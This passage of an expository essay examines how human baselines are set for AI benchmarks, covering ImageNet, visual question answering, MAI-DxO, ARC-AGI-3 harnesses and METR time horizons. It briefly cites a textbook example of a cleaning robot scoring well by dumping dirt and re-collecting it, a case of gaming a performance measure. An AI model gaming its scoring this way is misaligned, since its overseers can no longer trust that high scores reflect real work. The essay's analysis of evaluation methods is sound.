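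All five labellers beat the models of early 2015 by 3 to 9 points. If any of them had set the human standard at the time, He and colleagues could not have announced that their network surpassed it.

Models have since caught up on the original images. Vasudevan and colleagues reported in *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022) that the best models scored above 97% under the multi-label key, about level with labeller E. When they reviewed the remaining mistakes by hand, they found that nearly half were correct answers missing from the key. ImageNet's original test set can therefore no longer show whether the best models or the best-trained people are more accurate.

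### How long people may look

Much of the testing of machine vision has moved to *visual question answering*, in which a system receives a picture and a question about it, but the human baselines have not become much clearer. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 papers that introduced visual question answering benchmarks. Fifty-two reported no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit for participants, and only one gave their screen resolution.

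Kang and colleagues tested how much such details matter by giving people 960 questions from ten benchmarks under different conditions. Participants saw some pictures for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short to move the eyes, and others for as long as they liked. They read some questions before the picture appeared and others only afterwards. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

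People who had only a glimpse and then read the question were right 66.9% of the time. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted, they were right 81.0% of the time. The gap reached 24 points on one benchmark. Kang and colleagues put the same questions to 20 models, and 13 beat the lower human figure while only six beat the higher one. The 20 include small and old models, so these counts don't indicate how the best systems of 2026 would compare. But a benchmark's authors could change whether seven of these models count as "human-level" by changing the conditions for human participants, without describing this as a change to the test.

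Either condition can be right, depending on the task. A glimpse suits tasks like noticing a pedestrian while driving, and unhurried viewing suits tasks like checking a photograph of a bridge for cracks. For general use, Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them take their time, since this is closest to how models take the test.

Even then, a screen can limit people in ways that do not limit a model. One of the ten benchmarks, V*, asks about small details in large pictures. Its published human score is 98.95%, but participants in *HumanVQA* scored only 60.6% on a sample of its questions under the best condition. They could not enlarge the pictures, and some of the details were probably too small to make out. On one V* question, 13 of 14 models of the most common design answered correctly, but no more than two of five people did in any condition. A superhuman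 score on such questions would mostly reflect the size of the display people used. Kang and colleagues advise benchmark authors to allow zooming or to state that the display limited the human score.

### What a report of a baseline should contain

The problem extends beyond pictures. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models and found that most lacked both the rigor and the documentation needed to support a claim about whether people or models do better. The usual faults are small samples of easily recruited people, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty, according to the summary of the review in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026).

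Wei and colleagues drew up a checklist for human baselines that covers design, recruitment, testing, analysis and reporting. Among other things, they recommend calculating beforehand how large a sample the comparison needs. The 2015 ImageNet claim relied on a human baseline of 1,500 images, which was too few to show whether the network was better. If the true error rates were 4.94% for the network and 5.1% for the person, the person would have to label roughly 150,000 images to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the whole ImageNet test set has only 100,000.

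*STREAM (ChemBio)* turns much of this advice into rules for the reports in which AI companies describe tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A company has to describe the participants and their resources, and give their scores and the time they were allowed. For full credit, it must also report how it motivated the participants, how long they spent on a typical question, how uncertain the scores are and how the human test differed from the model's. For example, it should disclose if only some of the participants answered each question, or if each expert answered only questions in their own field.

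A company may also omit the human baseline if it explains why and offers another point of comparison. The standard allows two main kinds of reason. Testing people may be infeasible, for instance because export-control law restricts who may see the questions, or uninformative, because earlier models already far outscored experts. The company could instead compare the model with a stronger one, or ask a panel of specialists in advance which score would worry them.

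A human baseline depends partly on how motivated the participants are. If experts hurry through a tedious test, they set a low baseline, and a model that beats it looks more dangerous than it is or, in a commercial comparison, better than it is.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from that spring with the then-new STREAM standard. It found that many of the recommended details were given inconsistently and a few were missing from all three reports. STREAM grades only the reporting, so full marks would not guarantee a good baseline. A developer who tested three tired colleagues could get full credit for describing them accurately.

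### A representative sample

Better reporting lets readers see whom a machine has matched, but two reports may still use quite different groups of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would standardize the comparison group as a demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). People and machines would do the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The proposal calls for a wide sample to capture the range of human ability, but limits it to educated adults because many real tasks require knowledge that people acquire only by growing up and going to school.

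The result would be a profile showing the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each of ten mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning. If a system were at the 99th percentile in one ability and the 30th in another, the profile would show the weakness that an overall average would hide. Burnell and colleagues consider a system that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten able to match almost anyone in the sample. They prefer this threshold to outperforming the best person because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. The maximum also tends to rise with sample size, so a laboratory could make it easier for its system to qualify as superhuman by testing fewer people.

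This would be a clear improvement on using one annotator or a handful of colleagues. Percentiles can mislead, though, when people's scores hardly differ. If nearly everyone scores between 97 and 99%, a system that scores 96% ranks near the bottom, although it makes only a few more mistakes per hundred answers. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw scores as well. Because of the education requirement, a system at the median of this sample would probably rank higher among all adults.

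A sample of the general public also contains very few translators or radiologists. It can show how a system compares with an educated adult, which is what Burnell and colleagues want to know, but a hospital would still need a baseline of radiologists.

### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues want to compare machines with everyone alive. They give each test question a difficulty level

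L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, and the base B sets how much harder each level is than the one below. With B = 10, a question that everybody can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can answer is at level 1, and one that a hundredth can answer is at level 2. If 2% of people would succeed, then p = 0.02 and L = −log₁₀(0.02), or about 1.7. A system that copes with questions at this level does something that one person in fifty can do. (In part of their calculations Romero and colleagues add half a level to every question, which would put this one at 2.2, so a reader needs to check which version a given level refers to.)

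Levels of this kind would let researchers compare results from tests of different difficulty, which percentages alone don't allow. A score of 90% on an easy test may be less impressive than 40% on a hard one. The levels would also remain useful after machines had mastered a benchmark, because a harder benchmark could use the same scale.

Nobody has given these questions to a sample of the world's population, so p has to be estimated. Romero and colleagues start with tests that have public results for some group, such as PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They give a language model the question and its correct answer, the share of test-takers who got it right, and descriptions of the test-takers and the world's population. They then prompt the model to estimate the percentage of the world's population that would answer correctly, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health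 and language, and for what people forget after leaving school.

They checked the method on cases where the true answer was known. They told a model how one subgroup of test-takers, such as younger people or those from a single country, had done on a question, and asked it to predict the result for everyone who took the test. This worked well on ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, where the five models' predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average and had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the true figures. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.7.

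The language models' estimates can be compared with a simpler method, which assumes that everybody did as well as the subgroup and makes no adjustment. On ICAR this guess was off by 6.8 points on average, and the models roughly halved that error. But on TIMSS, whose takers came from dozens of countries, the unadjusted figures had a correlation of about 0.83 with the truth, clearly higher than the models achieved. By this measure the models' adjustment made the estimates worse, and a scale for the whole world needs the adjustment to work for such international groups.

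The check was also easier than estimating for the whole world. Each subgroup was part of the larger group it was used to predict, and everyone in that group had taken the test. A worldwide estimate has to cover people unlike anyone in the data, such as adults who never went to school. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the models have Western biases and that errors grow with cultural distance. They expect better models and more data to fix these problems. They may be right, but they have no results for the world's population to test this against.

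Their estimates raise doubts about one part of the scheme. They had a language model use written criteria to rate each question from 0 upwards on 18 kinds of demand, including attention, knowledge and comprehension. They then calculated the base B that would make these ratings fit the estimated success rates. For attention, B was about 17, so each step up in the rating meant that about a seventeenth as many people would succeed. For knowledge, it was about 5. For comprehension, it was near 1, which means that the estimated success rate was about the same for questions with high and low ratings. No logarithm to base 1 exists, so the formula can't turn those ratings into levels. Either the criteria don't capture what makes a text hard for people to understand, or the estimated success rates are wrong.

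These problems weaken the numbers more than the idea of a common scale. Researchers could give a few dozen of the questions to representative samples in several very different countries and see how close the language models come. Until someone does, a level on the scale is an informed guess about most of humanity.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026, Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that an AI system called MAI-DxO had far outperformed doctors at diagnosis. The study appeared in *Science* the same day. In MAI-DxO, several AI participants propose diagnoses, debate them and check one another's reasoning, like a panel of doctors. The system asks questions about a simulated patient and orders tests step by step before giving a diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36%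 for generalist physicians with reference materials.

Allowing reference materials addresses part of an earlier criticism. When Microsoft released a first version of the study in 2025, the system scored 85.5% and 21 experienced physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians could not consult the textbooks and colleagues doctors normally rely on, and that 21 were too few to support broad conclusions. In the new study, physicians without references were right in 22% of cases and those with textbooks and web search in 36%, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The tools improved the physicians' results by more than half but closed less than a quarter of the gap to the system, though access to colleagues might have narrowed it further.

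The same report attributes a similar objection, about the choice of physicians, to the technology site TechCrunch. The doctors in the study were internists and general practitioners, but hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. A specialist in the right field would presumably do better than 36%. However, someone first has to work out which specialist a patient needs, and a generalist often does this, so the study is more informative about that stage of care than about specialist care.

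The choice of cases also affects the comparison. Medical journals publish cases because they are unusual and instructive, so 304 of the hardest are very different from the usual patients at a local surgery. Microsoft also tested the system on more typical emergency cases, where it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. That lead of 33 points was down from 47 on the journal cases, mostly because the physicians did better. It might well shrink further on everyday complaints, which doctors see constantly.

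The patients in the study of Microsoft's diagnostic system were simulated. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish any effect on patients' health. A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, and a doctor can notice things that nobody wrote into the case. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

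With these terms filled in, Microsoft's claim is narrower than "better than doctors" but still strong. In simulations of very hard published cases, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis more than twice as often as generalists who could look things up. Its lead was 47 percentage points, while the ImageNet claim of 2015 rested on a sixth of a point and would have failed against a better-trained person. A lead as large as MAI-DxO's is much harder to explain by the choice of people, though only a test with specialists and teams can show how much of it would remain.

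## Agency as something to copy and to score

An object detector finds the objects in a picture and stops, while Microsoft's diagnosis system ordered tests and used the results to decide what to ask next. That is a modest case of *agency*, the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions and adjusting them to what happens. Agency is harder to score than detection because each correct action depends on how the last one turned out, so nobody can list the correct actions in advance the way annotators can draw the correct boxes for a detector.

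People often confuse agency with intelligence, autonomy and consciousness. Intelligence is, roughly, how well someone works out what to do across many kinds of problem. A program that solves hard equations on request is intelligent but has hardly any agency, while a robot vacuum cleaner that steers round a chair has a little agency and not much intelligence. Autonomy is acting without a person's supervision. A software agent that needs a person's approval before every step still chooses its steps, so it has agency but little autonomy. A lawn sprinkler on a timer is the opposite, because it runs unsupervised but doesn't adjust to the rain. Consciousness means having experiences, which the definition of agency doesn't require.

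### Acting humanly and acting rationally

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made the agent the central idea of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. They define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, whether a person, a robot or a program that sorts email. They classify the goals of AI by whether a machine should match people or an ideal of rationality, and whether it should do so in its thinking or only in its behaviour. They call the two goals for behaviour acting humanly and acting rationally.

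Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine acts humanly, so a machine does better by getting a sum wrong on purpose, whereas a rational agent would give the right answer. Russell and Norvig call an agent rational if it chooses the action that it can expect to do best by some *performance measure*, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. The choice need not turn out to be right, so someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast has acted rationally even if the day stays dry.

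The designer chooses the performance measure and can choose badly. Russell and Norvig imagine a designer who scores a vacuum-cleaning robot by how much dirt it picks up. The robot could score highly by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again, so they advise designers to score how clean the floor is instead.

A researcher who wants a machine to act rationally can still use people as the yardstick by comparing how often the machine and a person succeed, or how many moves each needs.

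### Whether agency belongs to an individual

All these definitions treat agency as something a single person or machine has more or less of. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject that assumption. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to things, in particular situations, and that it comes with being answerable for what one does. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured".

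Timaite and Castelle take some of their evidence from grammar. Some languages mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", and in Samoan such markers can show whom a speaker regards as an agent. They also cite a study in which some people who had talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others didn't. If observers can disagree about the same program, its agency can't be simply a fact about its internal workings. Timaite and Castelle also suspect a motive behind the usual way of talking, since a company can more easily shift the blame for harm onto its product if the product counts as an agent.

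This is a good argument about responsibility, since no test score can settle who should answer for a program that empties somebody's bank account. The argument is weaker against measurement, because the number of moves a program needs to finish a game doesn't depend on who is watching. But it does raise a practical problem in interpreting that number, because readers have to decide whether to credit the AI model alone or also the software and people that prepared it. The best-known test of agency in 2026 ran into this problem.

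### Games without instructions

That test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games released in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Mike Knoop and François Chollet set up the foundation, a nonprofit, and the benchmark is based on Chollet's theory of intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to act, whereas the two earlier versions used still puzzles in which the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to infer the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other.

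The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing moves while the player thinks. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the rules are or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one public game in which the player carries a symbol that must match a target and turns it by touching a rotation marker. The player has limited energy, which each refuelling station can top up once.

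The benchmark's designers divide what the player does into four components. *Exploration* is pressing keys to find out what they do. *Modelling* is working out how the game behaves well enough to predict what will happen next, for example by learning that the marker turns the symbol. *Goal-setting* is deciding what to aim for, such as making the symbol match the target. *Planning and execution* is finding a route the player has enough energy to complete, and changing it when a refuelling station turns out to be empty.

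The term "goal-setting" overstates what ARC-AGI-3 tests. Each game has a win condition fixed by its developer, so the player discovers a goal rather than choosing one. The instructions to the AI models even state that their goal is to win. A person who decides to learn the piano, or to give it up, exercises a kind of agency that none of the games test.

The games also assume some *Core Knowledge*, psychologists' term for a small stock of understanding that people seem to have from birth or soon after. They use only four parts of it: the idea that objects hold together and persist, basic geometry such as inside and outside, simple physics such as bouncing, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. They exclude letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go", so schooling should give no advantage. The first part is close to the understanding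 of objects that infants show and that still photographs hardly test. A machine has to acquire an equivalent of Core Knowledge from its training data.

Each game also had to be new. The designers compared it with existing video games and with their own earlier ones. They judged two of their own games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the final 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 are fully private and reserved for a yearly competition.

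### The people who set the baseline

The foundation tested the games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The 486 participants tried 414 candidate games, usually for less than ten minutes each. Each participant got a fixed fee of $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first encounter with it.

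The foundation sums this up by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is true in the sense that each game was solved by somebody, but a typical person might not solve them all, and a game that eight out of ten people failed could still have qualified. The foundation also excluded the sessions of participants who rushed through with little effort, which is reasonable but makes the remaining group somewhat better at the games than everyone who took part.

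When a machine plays, the score depends on how many actions it needs. For one level, the paper defines it as

S = min(1.15, h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the machine took and h is the human baseline. To find h, the designers rank everybody who finished the level by number of actions and take the person in the middle, or the slower of the middle two. People who gave up do not count. The baseline is therefore the median finisher, who did better than the median participant on any level that many people failed.

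Suppose this person needs 20 actions and the machine needs 40. Then h / a is 0.5, and its square is 0.25, so the machine scores 25% for the level. With 20 actions it would score 100%, and with 200 only 1%. The designers square the ratio because a plain ratio would give half marks for taking twice as long, which they thought too generous. The figure of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from swamping everything else. (The paper describes it as a limit of 115% per level, but the formula as printed squares it and so allows about 132%.)

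A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth. The game's score is also capped at the weighted share of levels that the machine has finished, so very fast play on early levels can't make up for missing the last one. The final score is the average over all games.

The weighting has odd consequences. A machine that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25% for the game. One that matches the person on four levels but never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 67%. If finishing the game matters most, the first machine did better. Official runs also end when a machine has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect negligible, because such a slow solution would earn at most 4% for that level. But a machine stopped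 on level two also loses the points for later levels, even if it would have finished them quickly.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A machine can think for an hour between moves, or write a copy of the game and try out thousands of moves there, without lowering its score. A person often finds it easier to press a key and see what happens than to work the answer out, and people earned the $5 bonus for solving a game in any number of moves. Counting actions therefore suits a player that can think with little effort. The designers defend the count as a single measure that penalises blind trial and error and also stands in for risk. This makes sense for a robot that could break something with each wrong move, but a person playing a harmless game on a screen has little reason to be so careful.

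### Results from March to December 2026

At the release in March, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next generation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%, and that the foundation studied 160 of their runs to find out why. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) says that in some runs a model noticed what an action did but did not fit it into a correct rule for the whole game. In others, the model mistook the game for a familiar one, or finished an early level without learning anything that helped on the next.

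By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 30.2%. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

The two scores came from different *harnesses*, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act during a test. The foundation's standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every model, that lets a model select notes to carry forward. The "provider adapter" harness uses features the model's maker offers its customers. These features preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long history into a summary.

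The foundation announced the results of its yearly competition, ARC Prize 2026, on December 4. By then OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), and Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness.

| Model | Reported by | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
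| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Systems competing for the prize money had to run offline on modest hardware. A company called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Another entry, described in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard with an openly available model and a single graphics card. It tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves, then writes the confirmed rules and the discarded guesses to files that it can consult later. Everything it learns during a game is stored in these files or in the model's current input.

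The standard scores rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in less than nine months, under an interface that OpenAI had criticized in July as unfair.

### Whether a player may remember

OpenAI's engineers could not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, was so bad at small puzzles. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the poor results to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work the game out afresh each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves as well.

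A person in that position would have a list of recent moves, a few scribbled remarks and no memory of having made them.

OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised long histories, which the old harness had cut off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI also estimated from the foundation's logs of human play that the average human tester would score 48% by the same formula. This estimate is a useful correction to the 100% figure, which is based on a composite of median finishers that hardly any actual person matches.

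The foundation had explained in April why it chose a plain harness, the software around a model. It wants to measure how well a general system copes with a problem that nobody prepared it for, as a member of the public does at the testing centre. An elaborate harness can contain much of the solution, and the score then partly measures the skill of the people who wrote it. To demonstrate this, the foundation published a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

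A team at Duke University built a harness while looking at a few of the public games. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The first result shows that the model could use the controls and read the grids, even though it receives the grids as text while a person sees a picture. The second shows that a strategy built around a few games may help little with others.

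This is a strong case against harnesses full of advice about the games, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no such advice and are used in OpenAI's ordinary products. Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he said that general settings are fair if their makers did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. He thought comparisons might be unequal when companies use different settings, but he considered this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

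TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that in the September results GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best score under the standard harness. The score depended far more on how much the model could remember than on its reasoning effort. The article also corrects a comparison that TNW had helped to spread, between Astra's 99.9% with the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% under the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

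ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and states in its testing policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The policy's aim is to give people and machines the same procedure, with no extra information for either. By that standard, the adapter is the fairer comparison with people, because participants in San Francisco kept their memories from one move to the next.

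A common interface is easier to justify for comparing models with one another, though it isn't neutral either. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when that reasoning is unavailable than a model trained to write good notes. Such a difference may partly explain Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra under the standard harness.

Other harnesses give models abilities well beyond human memory. Zeng and colleagues built one, called Schema, in which the model writes a program that imitates the game. The harness checks the program against every move so far, searches inside it for a good plan, and stops the plan as soon as the real game does something unexpected. With Claude Fable 5, the score on the public games rose from 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding software to 99.2%, and the system needed only 57% as many actions in total as the human baseline. On the ten hardest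 games, with a weaker model, removing any one of these parts cut the score from 72.9% to between 52.4% and 62.3%. The human participants had no way to replay their whole history exactly or to search through thousands of imagined moves. The result therefore shows that a model with these tools can beat a person without them, which is useful to know if the model will have such tools in its work.

Rodionov's experiments suggest that stronger models need this help less. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, a coding agent that had to keep only a written description of the game, but could also run code, finished every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A more elaborate version with exact checking scored higher. Rodionov warns that the model is newer than the games, so its training data might have included them, and he claims only that the public set is exhausted.

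The public games are easier than the private ones according to the April paper, but harder than the semi-private set according to ARC Prize's current policy. This is another reason to treat scores on the public games with care, and it means that OpenAI's 38.3% can't be compared directly with the official scores in the table.

### What beating the baseline showed

The designers define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. They counted ARC-AGI-3 as beaten once a system matched human action efficiency on games new to it, averaged over the private sets. GPT-6 Astra did this in September on the semi-private games, with the adapter. OpenAI announced an era of AGI, but the foundation, which had built the test to measure the gap between machines and AGI, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that the evidence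 was lacking.

The foundation's position follows from its definition of AGI, even though it may look like a change of mind made when the answer became inconvenient. If AGI means acquiring *any* human skill, one skill that people pick up easily and a machine doesn't is enough to show that the machine falls short. Success at one kind of skill removes only one counterexample. ARC-AGI-3 can therefore provide evidence that a machine lacks AGI but not that it has it, which is the reverse of Turing's game.

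However, failure was weaker evidence of inability than it seemed in March, because a model that forgets its reasoning after each move may fail for that reason. The Duke result had already suggested this, since the same model went from zero to a nearly full score on one game when the software around it changed. Part of the gap came from the harness, but the later rise in scores under the standard harness shows that the models also improved a great deal.

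Astra worked out the rules of games that were not public and won them in fewer moves than most people who finished them. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called this a "meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published. But people outside the company can't easily tell how much the model had practised on similar games. The foundation believes that companies' models had become familiar with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour in its reasoning without being told the code. The standard harness prevents outside software from supplying a strategy, but it doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

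"As efficiently as a person" can refer to cost as well as the number of moves. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered the 55 semi-private games. Participants played about nine games in a session, so the foundation paid them roughly $13 to $16 a game, plus $5 for each one they solved. Even if they had solved only one game in five, each solution would have cost less than $85. People were still far cheaper in September, even though they used more moves.

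The range of skills is also narrow. Every task takes place on a small grid that changes only when the player acts, involves no other people, and requires no skill that takes more than about twenty minutes to learn. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, on tasks that require new ideas, and its paper describes the gap being measured as a moving target. Updating the test is a sensible way to find what machines can't yet do, but it means that no single version can show that the gap has closed.

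### Making coffee and cleaning floors

Puzzles on a grid of coloured cells don't test physical action. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, suggested a test of physical agency, now known as the coffee test, in which a robot goes into an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, the machine, the coffee and a mug, and work out how the machine operates. Most adults can do this in a stranger's home.

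Wozniak's coffee test needs no human baseline, since anyone can see whether there is coffee in the mug. It is not yet a benchmark, because Wozniak did not specify a set of houses, a time limit or a number of attempts. A company could film one success in a tidy kitchen and leave out the failures. A robot that passed would show that it can cope with unfamiliar kitchens, whether or not anyone wanted it to make coffee.

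BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark that researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere introduced in 2022, is based on a survey of what people want robots to do. The researchers collected about 2,000 everyday activities and asked 1,461 people how much they would benefit if a robot did each one for them. Tedious cleaning ranked near the top and games near the bottom. The finished benchmark has 1,000 activities in simulated homes and other buildings. For each activity, people wrote down the conditions that must hold at the start and at the end, such as certain dishes being clean and inside a cabinet, and a program checks whether the robot has met the end conditions.

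A survey of what people want robots to do takes its tasks from human wishes, while the coffee test takes its task from human ability. The two can differ, since most people can open a birthday present but few want a robot to do it for them. A survey is a better guide to what would be useful, though its results depend on who answered it. It is a worse guide to how general a robot's abilities are, because a robot could be very good at mopping and unable to do anything else.

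Simulation makes the tests repeatable, but the tasks are still hard for robots. In a late 2025 competition on 50 of the activities, entrants could train their robots on 200 demonstrations of each activity, which people had recorded by steering the simulated robot. The winning entry scored about 26%, including partial credit for meeting some of a task's conditions. People had completed these tasks with the same simulated body, so the body's limits don't explain the low score. The result is a year old, so it is weak evidence of what the best robots can do in late 2026.

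The competition and ARC-AGI-3 test nearly opposite parts of agency. Entrants in the competition knew the tasks in advance and had demonstrations to copy. The hard part was seeing, moving and handling objects for several minutes without a mistake that spoiled the rest of the task. An ARC-AGI-3 player gets no demonstrations, but every key press works perfectly. Wozniak's robot would face both difficulties, because it would have to use an unfamiliar coffee machine and handle the mug without dropping it.

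## Human time and paid work as units of AI progress

Wozniak's robot would have to combine sight, movement and planning to make one cup of coffee. In his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed a far wider test of combined abilities. His *employment test* measures progress by the fraction of people's paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. In his lecture slides, Nilsson presented it alongside the Turing test and listed jobs including convention planner, cleaner, receptionist, computer programmer and roofer's helper.

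A chess engine needs only one ability, but a receptionist has to understand what a visitor wants, find the right person and calm somebody whose appointment has gone missing, sometimes all at once. Testing a machine on the receptionist's job therefore also tests whether its abilities work together. The employment test replaces Turing's interrogator, who looks for signs that the machine is not a person, with an employer, who cares whether the work is worth paying for. Because the score is the fraction of all jobs a machine can do, doing one job superbly hardly raises it.

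Nilsson's fraction is hard to calculate. A machine that could do nine tenths of every job might get no credit. The computer scientist Ernest Davis also points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process rather than simply doing what people did before. A dishwasher gets dishes clean, but it would fail a test that required it to scrub a pan at the sink.

Researchers have mostly tested AI on individual tasks instead of whole jobs. Some measure a task by how long it takes a person, and others by whether a professional would accept the result.

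### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures software tasks by how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure of AI ability, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

The researchers began with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script (a small program of typed commands), take a person a few seconds. Fixing a fault in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. A program marks every attempt.

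The researchers then timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in 30 minutes and the other in 120, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 75. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

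Each model attempted each task about eight times. Only success or failure counted, however long the model took. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the model's record. When t equals h, p is 1/2 whatever β is, which is why h is the 50% point.

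Suppose a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 1. Its chance of success is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task, and 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, on a four-hour task. The model therefore has a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the shorter figure is more useful to anyone who needs dependable work. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

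The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for the best models of March 2025, doubling about every 207 days. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR then began to run out of tasks, because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to distinguish reliably between strong models.

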